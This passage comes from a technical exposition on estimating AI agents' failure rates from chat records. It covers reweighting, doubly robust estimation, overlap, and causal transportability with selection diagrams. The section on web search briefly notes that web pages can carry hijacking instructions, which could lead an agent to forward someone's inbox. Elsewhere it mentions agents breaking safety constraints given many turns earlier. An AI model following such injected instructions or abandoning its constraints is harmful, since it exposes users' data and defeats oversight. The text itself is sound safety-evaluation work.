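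Adil and Błasiok discard records above the limit and prove that the error is small if few target cases exceed it. In the example, 30% of agent tasks would exceed a limit of 10, and discarding the money requests would give an estimate of 3.1, slightly below the plain chat average.

Shimodaira proposed a gentler adjustment, raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), this flattening makes the weights more robust but biased, while the full weights are unbiased but numerically unstable. Taking square roots of the weights in the example and normalising them gives 10.6 per 100,000. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) instead replaces the largest weights with values from a curve fitted to them. The curve is also a check on the effective sample size, which becomes unreliable when the curve's tail is too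 heavy.

With *self-normalised* weights, the developer divides the weighted failures by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This cancels any error that multiplies every weight by the same factor, such as a forgotten correction for the sizes of the training sets, but introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses such weights to score language models on the mix of cases expected in deployment. Normalising cannot undo clipping. It raises the clipped estimate only from 13.1 to 16.4, because the money requests still count for too little relative to the others.

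Before normalising, the developer should check that the weights average about 1. In the clipped example they average 0.8. The weighted chat record should also match the agent record on any feature the developer can measure, such as average request length. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) builds such conditions into the fitting of the ratio. It also splits the error of a weighted estimate into sampling noise and bias from wrong weights. More source data reduces only the noise. If the developer's classifier gave money requests a weight of 20 instead of 30, the estimate would settle at 23.1 per 100,000 no matter how many chats the developer added.

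Older theory mostly assumed the weights had a known upper limit, but with continuous features they may have none. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, proved that both the least-squares fit above and a logistic version can still reach nearly the best possible error rates if very large ratios are rare enough. They also found conditions under which a prediction model fitted to unweighted source data works well in the target. In their simulations, this unweighted model sometimes beat a weighted one that used the true ratio. These results suggest a developer could learn how failures depend on $x$ from unweighted chats, then average the predictions over agent tasks. The raw chat average could still be a poor estimate of the agent rate.

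Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, avoid fitting an unbounded function. They compare the target with a mixture of source and target:

$$\phi(x)=\frac{P^*(x)}{(1-\alpha)P(x)+\alpha P^*(x)},\qquad w(x)=\frac{(1-\alpha)\phi(x)}{1-\alpha\phi(x)}.$$

The ratio $\phi$ cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. The method estimates $\phi$, truncates it just below that limit and converts it back to $w$. With $\alpha=1/2$, money requests have $\phi=1.935$, which converts to a weight of 30. An estimate of 1.90 would convert to 19, and 1.97 to 66, so an error of less than 2% in $\phi$ can reduce the weight by more than a third or more than double it. The proof also requires the number of unlabelled samples from both settings to grow with the labelled source data, and a developer with few agent tasks may not have enough unlabelled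 samples.

### Adding a model of the outcome

A developer can also fit an outcome model $m(x)$, which predicts the chance of failure from the features of a case, and average its predictions over agent tasks. In *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) compared this method with reweighting in a simulated experiment on whether AI helps people review code. The experiment had too few experienced reviewers. Over 50 runs, both methods came close to the true effect for the full population, but the reweighted estimates varied much more. An outcome model gains precision by assuming that failures follow a pattern, and it can be badly wrong if they do not.

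*Doubly robust* estimation combines the two. With $N$ chat records and $N^*$ agent tasks, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N^*}\sum_{j=1}^{N^*} m(X_j^*)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat w(X_i)\,\big[Y_i-m(X_i)\big].$$

The first term is the average prediction for agent tasks, and the second corrects it using the weighted prediction errors from chat. Under covariate shift, the estimate is consistent (it approaches the true rate as the samples grow) if either the outcome model or the weights are right. When the outcome model is right, its errors average zero for every kind of case, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If only the weights are right, the second term removes the model's error from the first.

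Suppose the developer's outcome model wrongly predicts 3.15 failures per 100,000 for every case, but the weights are correct. The first term is 3.15 and the correction is 29.95, so the estimate is 33.1. If instead the outcome model is correct but all the weights are wrongly set to 1, the first term is 33.1 and the correction is zero. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 3.15.

Partial errors multiply, since the bias is the chat average of

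$$\big[\hat w(X)-w(X)\big]\big[P(Y=1\mid X)-m(X)\big].$$

If the weight for money requests is 10% too low, reweighting alone underestimates the agent rate by 3 per 100,000. If the outcome model's prediction for those requests is also 10% off, the doubly robust estimate is wrong by 0.3 per 100,000.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied the method to AI evaluations. They wanted to estimate the average rating that people in a target population would give a system's replies. The available human ratings came from a different mix of people and conversations from the target, and some raters had dropped out. The researchers also had a language model rate each reply as a person with given characteristics would. They used these ratings as an extra input to the outcome model, without assuming they were correct. Their weights corrected for both the different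 mix and the dropouts.

The experiments used three datasets, with 40 trials per setting, and varied the size of the covariate shift, the dropout rate and the quality of the automated ratings. The first dataset was fully synthetic. The second had 1,000 real conversations from the PRISM collection, which GPT-5 rated for helpfulness from 1 to 100 in place of human raters. The third had 300 conversations from the DICES collection, which humans rated for harmfulness from 1 to 4. The table gives the average error and the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value, which should be about 95%.

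| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of source ratings | 0.73; 6% | 1.30; 0% | 0.10; 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 0.48; 0% | 25.49; 0% | 0.17; 7% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.06; 44% | 0.83; 2% | 0.05; 4% |
| Doubly robust, two separate models for the weights | 0.07; 85% | 0.68; 82% | 0.05; 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights fitted directly | 0.03; 100% | 0.46; 93% | 0.02; 86% |

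On real conversations, reweighting alone did worse than no correction. Part of its 25-point error on PRISM may have arisen because its weights were not self-normalised, since weights that are too low on average shrink every rating. The doubly robust method with directly fitted weights had the smallest error on all three datasets, although its intervals missed the true value 14% of the time on DICES.

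These results support the method for ratings, where every record carries information, but they are weaker evidence for rare failures. A developer with ten failures among money requests has little data for learning an outcome model, and those same failures dominate the correction term. Automated grading of agent tasks could help, but some properties of the grader may not carry over. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that even if a grader makes the same kinds of mistake in two datasets, the probability that its verdicts are correct changes with the true failure rate. If a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless case in 1,000, about 3% of its flags would be real failures at the chat rate of 3.15 per 100,000, and about 23% at a rate of 33.1 per 100,000.

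### What reweighting cannot detect

In the worked example, if access to tools triples the failure rate for money requests, the true agent rate is 93.1 per 100,000. The reweighted estimate is still 33.1, with the same standard error and effective sample size, because the formula uses no agent outcomes. A doubly robust estimate does not reflect the change either, because its outcome model is fitted to the same chat failures. Guerdan and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that the conditional failure rate does not change, and leave relaxing it to future work.

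In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change on a system that sorts user requests and declines to answer when it is unsure. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of its accepted answers fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the inputs stayed the same and only the outcomes changed, reweighting by input frequency could not correct the estimate. Monitoring detected a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. Enabe and Provasi's error guarantee failed once in their tests on real data, and the failure tracked the size of the change in outcomes.

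For language models, the unrecorded part of a shift may be large. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, argue that established corrections deal only with observable differences. The text of a request does not show what the agent will find in a file ten steps later, or whether anybody will be watching. Multi-site studies, described in the section on bounds, also found that reweighting explained little of the difference between sites.

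A developer can test the covariate shift assumption, but *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) does so with labelled outcomes from both settings, and reweighting was supposed to make labelled agent outcomes unnecessary. In the example, 300 agent tasks would include about 90 that concern money. The chance of seeing no failures among those 90 is 91% if the failure rate is unchanged and 76% if it has tripled, so seeing none would hardly distinguish the two. To have about an 80% chance of detecting the tripling at the 5% significance level, the developer would need about 2,600 graded money tasks, or nearly 9,000 agent tasks in all.

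## Overlap: what the chat record must contain

Overlap means that every kind of agent task also occurs in chat. When the features take separate values, it requires

$$P^*(x)>0\;\Longrightarrow\;P(x)>0\qquad\text{for every }x.$$

When features vary continuously, any exact value has probability zero, so the condition applies to sets of cases. Any set that has positive probability among agent tasks must also have positive probability in chat.

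The chat record must cover the kinds of tasks agents are given, but it can also contain tasks that agents are never given, such as sonnets and homework. Those records get a weight of zero. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, note the same asymmetry in comparisons of treated and untreated people, where a claim about the treated group alone requires only that the untreated group include similar people.

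Weights can be arbitrarily large even when overlap holds. In an example from Liu and colleagues, source cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target has density $-\log x$. Every target case has a counterpart in the source, but the weight grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0. *Strict overlap* sets a fixed limit on the weights, and the guarantees for many modern estimators depend on it.

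A developer can check for overlap without grading any agent tasks, because overlap depends only on features. Medical researchers call this condition positivity and often skip the check. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* found that 54 of 79 studies did not mention the assumption and 20 reported checking for violations.

### Chance gaps and structural gaps

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish stochastic from deterministic positivity. Stochastic positivity fails when a case that the source could have produced is missing from the record by chance, and deterministic positivity fails when the source cannot produce the case at all. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the example of people born without a uterus, who cannot have a hysterectomy, so no quantity of hospital records would show the operation's effect on them.

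Collecting more chats can fill a gap in the record only if the chat product can produce the missing case. If a kind of request occurs once in two million chats, a record of one million chats has a 61% chance of containing none, and a record of ten million has a 0.7% chance. But a chat product without tools has no counterpart to an agent about to act with two hundred earlier tool results in its context, so more chats would not help.

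The record contains zero cases whether the product rules them out or they are missing by chance, so the developer has to use knowledge of the product to decide which kind of gap it is. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because a gap due to chance can also be too large to fill. By the rule of three, a kind of case that is absent from a million chats makes up at most 3 per million of chat use, with 95% confidence. If it makes up 30% of agent tasks, its weight is at least 100,000. To collect 10,000 examples, enough to expect about ten failures at a rate of 100 per 100,000, the developer would need more than three billion chats. For example, a user could paste two hundred tool results into a chat by hand, so the absence of such chats is in principle due to chance, but the developer could hardly collect enough of them.

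### How many records thin overlap requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, calculated how many source records a weighted average needs when overlap holds. The answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the target from the source,

$$D=\sum_x P^*(x)\log\frac{P^*(x)}{P(x)},$$

which is the average log weight over target cases. With natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*. About $e^D$ source records are both necessary and sufficient, provided the log weights of target cases cluster around their average. The intuition is that a typical agent task has a weight of about $e^D$, so tasks like it are $e^D$ times rarer in chat, and it takes roughly that many chats to find one.

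In the worked example, $D$ is 1.26 and $e^D$ is 3.5. That few chats are enough only for a rough average of something common. For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis restrict the target to cases in which the event occurs. The divergence then becomes the average log weight among agent failures, minus the log of the agent failure rate. That is 3.14 + 8.01, or 11.16 nats, which corresponds to about 70,000 chats. A record of that size would contain on average 0.7 failures on money requests, so the estimate only begins to work at roughly that size, and a precise estimate would need many more chats.

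Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition for the reweighted estimate to be consistent. For practically every target failure $x$, the number of source records must become large compared with $w(x)$ divided by the target failure rate. For money requests that ratio is 30 / 0.000331, or about 90,600, and the million chats are about 11 times that. In their set-up, the source has to cover only the target cases that can fail, but a developer could rely on this only by knowing in advance which agent tasks are safe.

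The estimated standard error can be misleading when there are too few records. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated 100 flips of a fair coin and reweighted them to resemble a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated error stayed fairly small from one draw to a million and misrepresented the actual error. They suggest checking whether the largest weight is a small share of the total, but they give a case in which this check fails. Suppose half of all agent tasks are of a kind that occurs once in ten million chats. A record of a million chats will probably contain none of them. Every chat in the record then has a weight of about one half, so no weight stands out and the effective sample size looks perfect. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and self-normalising would remove it.

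### Weights over a long run

For an agent, a case can be a whole run. Let $x_t$ be what enters the context at step $t$, both the model's output and the reply it gets. The weight of a run of $T$ steps is

$$w(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P^*(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence of a run is the sum of the average divergences at each step. If each step adds 0.2 nats, 100 steps add 20, and the developer needs about $e^{20}$ records, or 485 million. A modest difference between chat and agent use can add about 0.2 nats per step, such as a feature found in half of chat turns and 80% of agent steps. If the same feature were found in 95% of agent steps, it would add about 0.5.

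| Divergence per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 2 | 12 | 148 |
| 0.2 nats | 7 | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 0.5 nats | 148 | 72 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |

At a billion conversations a day, the last figure would take 14 billion years to collect. Each conversation would also need 100 turns, and few chats are that long. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because for the feature found in 80% of steps, the log weight of a run varies by about 5.5 nats, a factor of about 250 in either direction. They also apply only to common outcomes. If 1% of runs fail and failed runs have typical weights, the requirement is 100 times larger.

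The replies the model receives probably account for much of the divergence. If the model responded identically to identical contexts, the factors for its own output would all equal 1, so only the factors for the replies could contribute. Replies come from a person in chat, but may come from a file system or a web page in agent use. A directory listing that is 100 times more common in agent use contributes 4.6 nats in one step.

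*Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* states the overlap condition for sequences of medical treatments. After any history that can occur in both the source and the target, every treatment that can come next in the target must also be possible in the source. The same reasoning applies to an agent's run. If chat cannot produce even one of the run's steps, the whole run cannot be weighted.

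An agent also shapes its own later inputs. One that opens every file in a folder sees different text from one that opens only the most likely file. The distribution $P^*$ therefore belongs to a particular model with particular tools and permissions, and the developer cannot sample from it until that system runs. A pilot provides runs, but only from pilot users. After an update, the model may act differently at one step and so encounter different contexts at later steps. Weights estimated from the old version's runs still reflect the contexts that version encountered. Users change too, and Anthropic found that more experienced users tend to give an agent more freedom.

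A developer can stop the weights from multiplying by weighting each step separately, using only that step's features. This gives an average failure rate per step, which can be used to calculate the ceiling described earlier on the task failure rate. But it assumes that a given kind of step fails at the same rate whatever came before it. The agents that broke safety constraints they had received many turns earlier are evidence against that assumption.

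### Many features

D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap becomes a very strong assumption when a record has many features, even if those features don't occur in sequence. Suppose no weight may exceed 99. The divergence is an average of log weights, so it cannot exceed log 99, or 4.6 nats, however many features the developer records. As features are added, they must therefore carry less and less new information about which setting a case came from. If each step of an agent's run added 0.2 nats, the run would reach the limit after 23 steps.

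Overlap also limits how much the average values of features can differ between chat and agent records. In an equal mixture of the two, suppose the odds that a record came from chat rather than an agent are between 1 to 99 and 99 to 1 for every combination of features. With 10,000 uncorrelated features, each scaled to a standard deviation of one, the two settings' averages can then differ by only about 0.1 per feature. The limit is looser when features are strongly correlated, as features of text usually are, because many correlated features carry only as much information as a few uncorrelated ones.

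A developer can test strict overlap by training a classifier to tell chat cases from agent cases in an equal mixture of the two. If every case has at least a 1% chance of coming from each setting, no classifier can be right more than 99% of the time. If a classifier is right 99.9% of the time, the odds that a case came from one setting rather than the other must be at least 999 to 1 for some cases.

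### The trade-off between coarse and fine features

The obvious remedy is to record less. Chat and agent tasks overlap completely on topic, since people ask about money in both. But a coarse category can hide a change of mix, as "about money" did earlier. Let $z$ be a coarse category that contains several fine kinds $x$, and suppose covariate shift holds for $x$. Then

$$P^*(Y=1\mid z)=\sum_{x\in z}P^*(x\mid z)\,P(Y=1\mid x).$$

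The chat failure rate for category $z$ has the same formula, but with the chat mix $P(x\mid z)$. The two rates agree if the mix within the category is the same in both settings, or if every $x$ in the category has the same failure rate. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) uses this formula to show that the covariate shift assumption can hold for the full features but fail for a summary of them.

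In chat, the fictitious developer's model fails on 100 of every 100,000 money requests. As before, questions about money are 0.95% of chats and 3% of agent tasks, while instructions to move money are 0.05% of chats and 27% of agent tasks. If the model fails on 50 per 100,000 questions and 1,050 per 100,000 instructions, its average failure rate on money requests is 100 per 100,000 in chat but 950 in the agent mix, with no change in its behaviour.

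| What the developer records | Largest weight | Estimated agent failures per 100,000 | What must be equal in chat and agent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3.15 | The overall failure rate |
| Topic | 30 | 33.1 | The rate for each topic |
| Topic, with money split into questions and instructions | 540 | 288 | The rate for each of the four groups |
| The same, plus the number of earlier tool results | Undefined | None | Overlap fails |

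The third estimate is the most believable, but it rests on about five failures among 500 chats and has a standard error of about 124. The second is nearly nine times lower and looks more precise. With coarse features, the estimate depends on a doubtful assumption. Finer features make that assumption more plausible, but eventually leave too little data for an estimate. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same problem in observational studies, where recording more about each person usually makes the comparison fairer but also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment, which reduces overlap.

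The developer can reduce the trade-off by removing information that identifies the group but isn't needed for a fair comparison, as D'Amour and colleagues suggest. For example, the format of a timestamp may reveal that a request came from an agent's log but have no effect on whether the model fails. This reasoning doesn't justify removing the presence of tools, which may well affect failure. But reweighting can't adjust for tools when none of the chats include them, so the developer has to leave this feature out and assume that it makes no difference.

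Some machine-learning methods automatically choose coarse features on which source and target appear alike. Johansson and colleagues show how this can go wrong. To adapt their example, suppose that the chat failures are exactly the urgent requests, and that the urgent requests are exactly those without an attachment in chat but exactly those with one in agent use. Half the requests in each setting are urgent, so urgency and attachments both look perfectly matched across the two settings. A filter that blocks requests without attachments would make no mistakes in chat, but if urgency causes failure, the filter would be wrong about every agent task. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* constructs a similar counterexample.

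### Limits that apply to every method

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves limits on how far a cleverer method could avoid this trade-off. The limits apply to any method that learns from labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, such as a developer's graded chats and ungraded agent tasks. The paper considers three assumptions: that covariate shift holds, that the unlabelled cases look similar in the two settings, and that a single simple rule predicts well in both. Covariate shift combined with only one of the others does not guarantee accurate predictions in the target setting. For any method and any sample sizes, there are problems that satisfy both assumptions and on which the method has at least an even chance of being wrong on at least half of the target cases. Similarity and a shared rule are enough together, and adding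 covariate shift to them brings no further benefit.

One of their constructions places source cases at the odd-numbered points of a line and target cases at the even-numbered points. No source case fails, but every target case does. Covariate shift still holds because no point belongs to both settings, so none can have two different failure rates. A simple rule that divides the line into intervals can barely distinguish the two sets of points. A chat failure rate of zero is therefore compatible with an agent failure rate of 0% or 100%, and more data of the same kinds would not settle which. Giving every missing point a tiny probability in the source would make overlap formally hold, but it would not solve the problem.

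Real requests are less contrived than this example, but they also vary so much that the same text seldom appears in both records. The assumption that the same text has the same failure rate therefore rules out almost nothing the developer could observe. To learn anything, the developer must also assume that similar requests fail at similar rates, and define what counts as similar.

Ben-David and colleagues also constructed two problems with the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to zero in the first problem and raises it from zero to 100% in the second. Covariate shift holds only in the first, but these data are not enough to tell which problem is which.

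Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under much stronger assumptions, the total sample needed can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows. In some settings, though, most of that sample can be unlabelled target cases, so ungraded agent logs are provably useful there. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) reasonably objects that people read too much into such hardness proofs, which show only that some problems are hard and leave open the ones that are easy to learn without a shift. The theorems show that a developer who relies on chat evidence for agents needs an assumption beyond covariate shift, but they do not predict that the evidence will fail.

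### A chat assistant with web search

An assistant that searches the web acts through a tool, so on a strict definition it is an agent. But people use it like a chat assistant, and a developer might well include its conversations in the chat record. Overlap depends more on the contexts these conversations contain than on whether they are labelled chat or agent.

Suppose that 5% of the million chats include a search and that 20% of agent tasks consist of looking something up and reporting back. If both involve a handful of search results, the lookup tasks have 50,000 counterparts among the chats, each with a weight of 4 (20% divided by 5%). Without search, the only comparable chats would be those in which a user had pasted in a web page, and the gap in overlap would be close to structural.

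The other 80% of agent tasks gain much less. A search conversation might hold five results, so it provides little evidence about a context with two hundred. It also contains no step at which the model could send a message or delete a file. The developer could restore overlap by recording only that the context includes text from the web, but the failure rate given that feature is unlikely to be the same for chat and agent tasks. A web page can contain instructions meant to hijack the model. If a search assistant follows them, the usual result is a misleading reply, whereas an agent with access to email might forward somebody's inbox. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where the data can include many people who match an applicant on the recorded features but differ in circumstances that nobody recorded.

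### Trimming to the region of overlap

When part of the target has no counterpart, statisticians often *trim*, which means they drop the cases outside the region of overlap and estimate the rate only for the rest. If the fictitious developer had no chats about money, trimming would leave writing and programming, which make up 70% of agent tasks. Their average failure rate is (0.10 × 1 + 0.60 × 5) / 0.70, or 4.4 per 100,000. This estimate is correct for agent tasks that do not concern money, but it is far too low for all agent tasks, where the average rate is 33.1 per 100,000 even if the model behaves exactly as it does in chat. The section on bounds covers limits on what the missing 30% could add.

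D'Amour and colleagues point out that the trimmed result can apply to the whole population under additional assumptions, such as a treatment effect that is the same for everyone. The equivalent assumption here would be that agents fail about as often on the dropped tasks as on the retained ones. That is hard to believe, because the dropped tasks, which have no chat counterpart, tend to involve long runs and powerful tools.

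Trimming can also remove nearly all the records. Suppose the best possible classifier is right 99.9% of the time on an equal mixture of chat and agent records, and the developer keeps only records with odds no more extreme than 99 to 1. By D'Amour and colleagues' formula, at most (1 − 0.999) / 0.01, or 10%, of the mixture can remain. If the classifier is right 99.99% of the time, the limit is 1%.

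The developer should also define the retained region by features that people can recognise, such as "tasks with no more than five tool results and no ability to send, delete or pay". This may discard some usable records, but a customer or regulator could check which tasks are included, which they could not do if the region were defined as "agent tasks that the classifier scored below 0.99".

Another option is to change the target instead of the data. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* explains that positivity failed for the question of what would happen if everyone attended services, because some kinds of people in the data never attended. *Intervention treatment distributions* notes that researchers can sometimes avoid such failures by studying treatment rules that depend on what people already do. A developer can similarly limit the agent.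 If the product stops after five tool results and cannot send, delete or pay, its tasks stay much closer to what the search conversations cover, and the trimmed claim describes the whole product.

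## Causal diagrams and the conditions for transport

A developer who reweights chat records has to decide which features of a case to match, and checking the weights can't show whether the choice was right. In causal transportability, the developer bases that choice on an explicit account of what causes failures and which of those causes may differ between chat and agent use. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed the theory for researchers who have run an experiment in one population and can only observe another. They complain that earlier writers listed threats to generalisation but rarely stated the assumptions under which it would succeed.

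### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each variable has a mechanism, a function that determines its value from its causes and unrecorded influences.

The notation $do(x)$ means that someone sets the variable $X$ to $x$, as in an experiment, instead of letting it take its usual value, so $P(y\mid do(x))$ can differ greatly from $P(y\mid x)$. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe an imaginary clinic where doctors give one treatment only to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom recover. If every patient received it, 40% would recover, more than with the alternative. So for recovery under this treatment, $P(y\mid x)$ is 0 and $P(y\mid do(x))$ is 0.4.

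A *selection diagram* is a causal diagram that the source and target share, plus a *selection node* pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. Where there is no selection node, the investigator assumes the mechanism is the same in both. Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues point out in *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) that leaving out an arrow or a selection node is therefore a stronger assumption than including one. If every variable has a selection node, the two settings share no mechanism and the source evidence is of no use.

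Pearl and Bareinboim write $X$ for the treatment and $Z$ for the recorded features, which earlier sections called $X$. This section follows their notation. A set of features $Z$ is *s-admissible* if it separates the selection nodes $S$ from the outcome $Y$:

$$Y\perp\!\!\!\perp S\mid Z,X\quad\text{in the diagram without the arrows into }X.$$

The arrows into $X$ drop out because an experimenter who assigns the treatment overrides whatever normally determines it. Differences in who seeks treatment therefore do not prevent transport.

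Separation means that $Z$ and $X$ block every path from $S$ to $Y$. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. In that case, the path is already blocked, and holding the variable fixed opens it. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but they become dependent once we know that at least one came up tails.

If $Z$ is s-admissible and the investigator measures it before treatment, then

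$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P^*(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

The first step averages over the target's features, which the treatment cannot have changed. The second replaces the target's effect for each $z$ with the source's, which s-admissibility allows. This is the best-known *transport formula*, and it combines experimental results from the source with the mix of cases in the target.

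### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim introduce the theory with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply in New York. The percentages below are invented.

Suppose first that $Z$ is age and that New York has a larger share of older people than Los Angeles. The treatment cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. Half the people in Los Angeles are older, so the treatment cures 60% of patients there overall. The selection node points to age, and age separates it from recovery, so the transport formula applies. If 75% of New Yorkers are older, the treatment would cure 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50% of them.

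Now suppose that nobody recorded age, and that $Z$ is skill in English, which depends on age but affects neither treatment nor recovery. In Los Angeles the younger patients all have high scores and the older ones all have low scores, so the trial again finds cure rates of 80% and 40%. In New York 75% of people have low scores. These are the same numbers as before. But if the two cities have the same ages and differ only in how people of a given age acquire the language, the scores are irrelevant to the treatment. The right formula is then

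$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=P(y\mid do(x)),$$

which gives 60%. If the cities do differ in age, and age determines scores in the same way in both, the answer is 50%.

Data on treatment, scores and recovery cannot settle whether the language diagram or the age diagram is right. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the age diagram can produce any joint distribution that the language diagram can. To choose between them, the investigator has to know why the scores differ.

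In their remaining example, $Z$ lies on the path from treatment to outcome. Let the treatment be a drug that lowers cholesterol, and let the outcome be heart disease. Among people on the drug, 5% of those with low cholesterol and 20% of those with high cholesterol develop the disease. In Los Angeles the drug brings 80% of patients to a low level, so 8% fall ill. New Yorkers respond less well to it, and only half of those who take it reach a low level. The formula is

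$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z\mid x),$$

which gives 12.5%. The weights now come from New Yorkers who take the drug. If only 20% of all New Yorkers have low cholesterol, weighting by the whole city would give 17%, because it would ignore what the drug does to cholesterol. The formula also assumes that taking the drug and having high cholesterol have no hidden common cause. Otherwise the levels seen among people who chose the drug would not show its effect.

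### An algorithm that finds a formula whenever one exists

Larger diagrams can require several such steps. The general method is to write the target quantity as $P(y\mid do(x),s)$, where $s$ marks the target, and rewrite it until no term contains both $do$ and $s$. The rewriting uses the *do-calculus*, three rules Pearl published in 1995 for exchanging experimental and observational quantities. Source experiments supply the terms without $s$, and observation of the target supplies the terms without $do$.

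In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) turned this into an algorithm that breaks the target quantity into factors and tries to obtain each one from either the source experiments or target observations. They proved that the algorithm is complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever the diagram permits one. It fails exactly when the diagram contains a pattern they call an *s-hedge*. The smallest such diagram has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden common cause of both, and a selection node pointing to the outcome.

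Their proof for that diagram constructs two worlds that would produce the same data, even with unlimited experiments in the source and unlimited observation of the target. In both worlds, a hidden fair coin picks which of two treatments each person takes, unless a doctor assigns one. Patients in the source recover only if they take the treatment their coin did not pick. Patients in the target recover only if they take the treatment their coin picked in the first world, but recover whichever treatment they take in the second. Since people in the target are only observed following their coins, everyone there is seen to recover in both worlds. If a doctor gave everyone in the target the same treatment, half would recover in the first world and all would recover in the second.

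Completeness assumes that the investigator knows the distributions exactly, so it does not address the uncertainty in estimating them from only ten failures. It also covers only assumptions that a diagram can express. A developer who also assumes that tools never lower the failure rate, for example, may be able to draw conclusions that the diagram alone does not support.

### Four diagrams for chat and agent use

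The same method can transport a failure rate from one observational record to another. There is no treatment in this case, so $do(x)$ does not appear in the formulas. Four diagrams represent different beliefs about how agent use differs from chat.

| Diagram | Causal arrows | Selection nodes point to |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Task mix | Kind of task → failure | Kind of task |
| (b) Tool access | Kind of task → failure; tool access → failure | Kind of task; tool access |
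| (c) Failure mechanism | Kind of task → failure | Kind of task; failure |
| (d) Split path | Kind of task → bad decision → harm | Kind of task; harm |

**(a) Only the task mix differs.** The kind of task separates the selection node from failure, so the transport formula becomes

$$P^*(y)=\sum_z P(y\mid z)\,P^*(z).$$

This is the reweighting formula, and it gives the worked example's 33.1 failures per 100,000. Covariate shift thus corresponds to a selection diagram in which only the mechanism that generates the features differs.

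The diagram also assumes, less obviously, that the kind of task and failure have no hidden common cause. Suppose that half the users in each setting give vague instructions, and that on money tasks the model fails 150 times per 100,000 with vague instructions and 50 times with clear ones. In chat, both groups ask about money equally often, so the average failure rate on money tasks is 100 per 100,000. In agent use, the vague users hand over money tasks three times as often as the others, which raises the average to 125 even though the users and the model are the same. The selection node and the user's habits both have arrows into the kind of task, so matching on the kind of task opens a path between the selection node and those habits. The developer would have to record vagueness as well.

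Even in this diagram, the developer needs to know the agent's mix of tasks. Mukundan and colleagues warn that past conversations alone cannot identify the process that produces users' later inputs, which may also depend on the interface and the model's replies.

**(b) Tool access differs.** Here the kind of task and tool access together separate the selection nodes from failure, so the diagram permits a formula:

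$$P^*(y)=\sum_z P(y\mid z,\text{tools})\,P^*(z).$$

But if no chat had tools, the chat record contains no estimate of $P(y\mid z,\text{tools})$, because overlap fails even though S-admissibility holds. A developer could estimate it experimentally by giving the model tools on a random sample of chat requests, roughly as the experiments in the next section do.

Having tools in some chats is not enough to estimate their effect on safety if the product decides when to offer them. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that sends harder questions to a larger model, which can make the larger model look worse than the smaller one. A product that turned on tools only for difficult requests could make tools look dangerous in the same way.

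**(c) The failure mechanism differs.** A developer might train the agent version further, so that its weights differ from the chat assistant's. The selection node then points directly at failure, and no set of features can block a direct arrow. The developer needs graded agent tasks, and once it has enough of them to calculate the agent failure rate directly, the chat record adds nothing.

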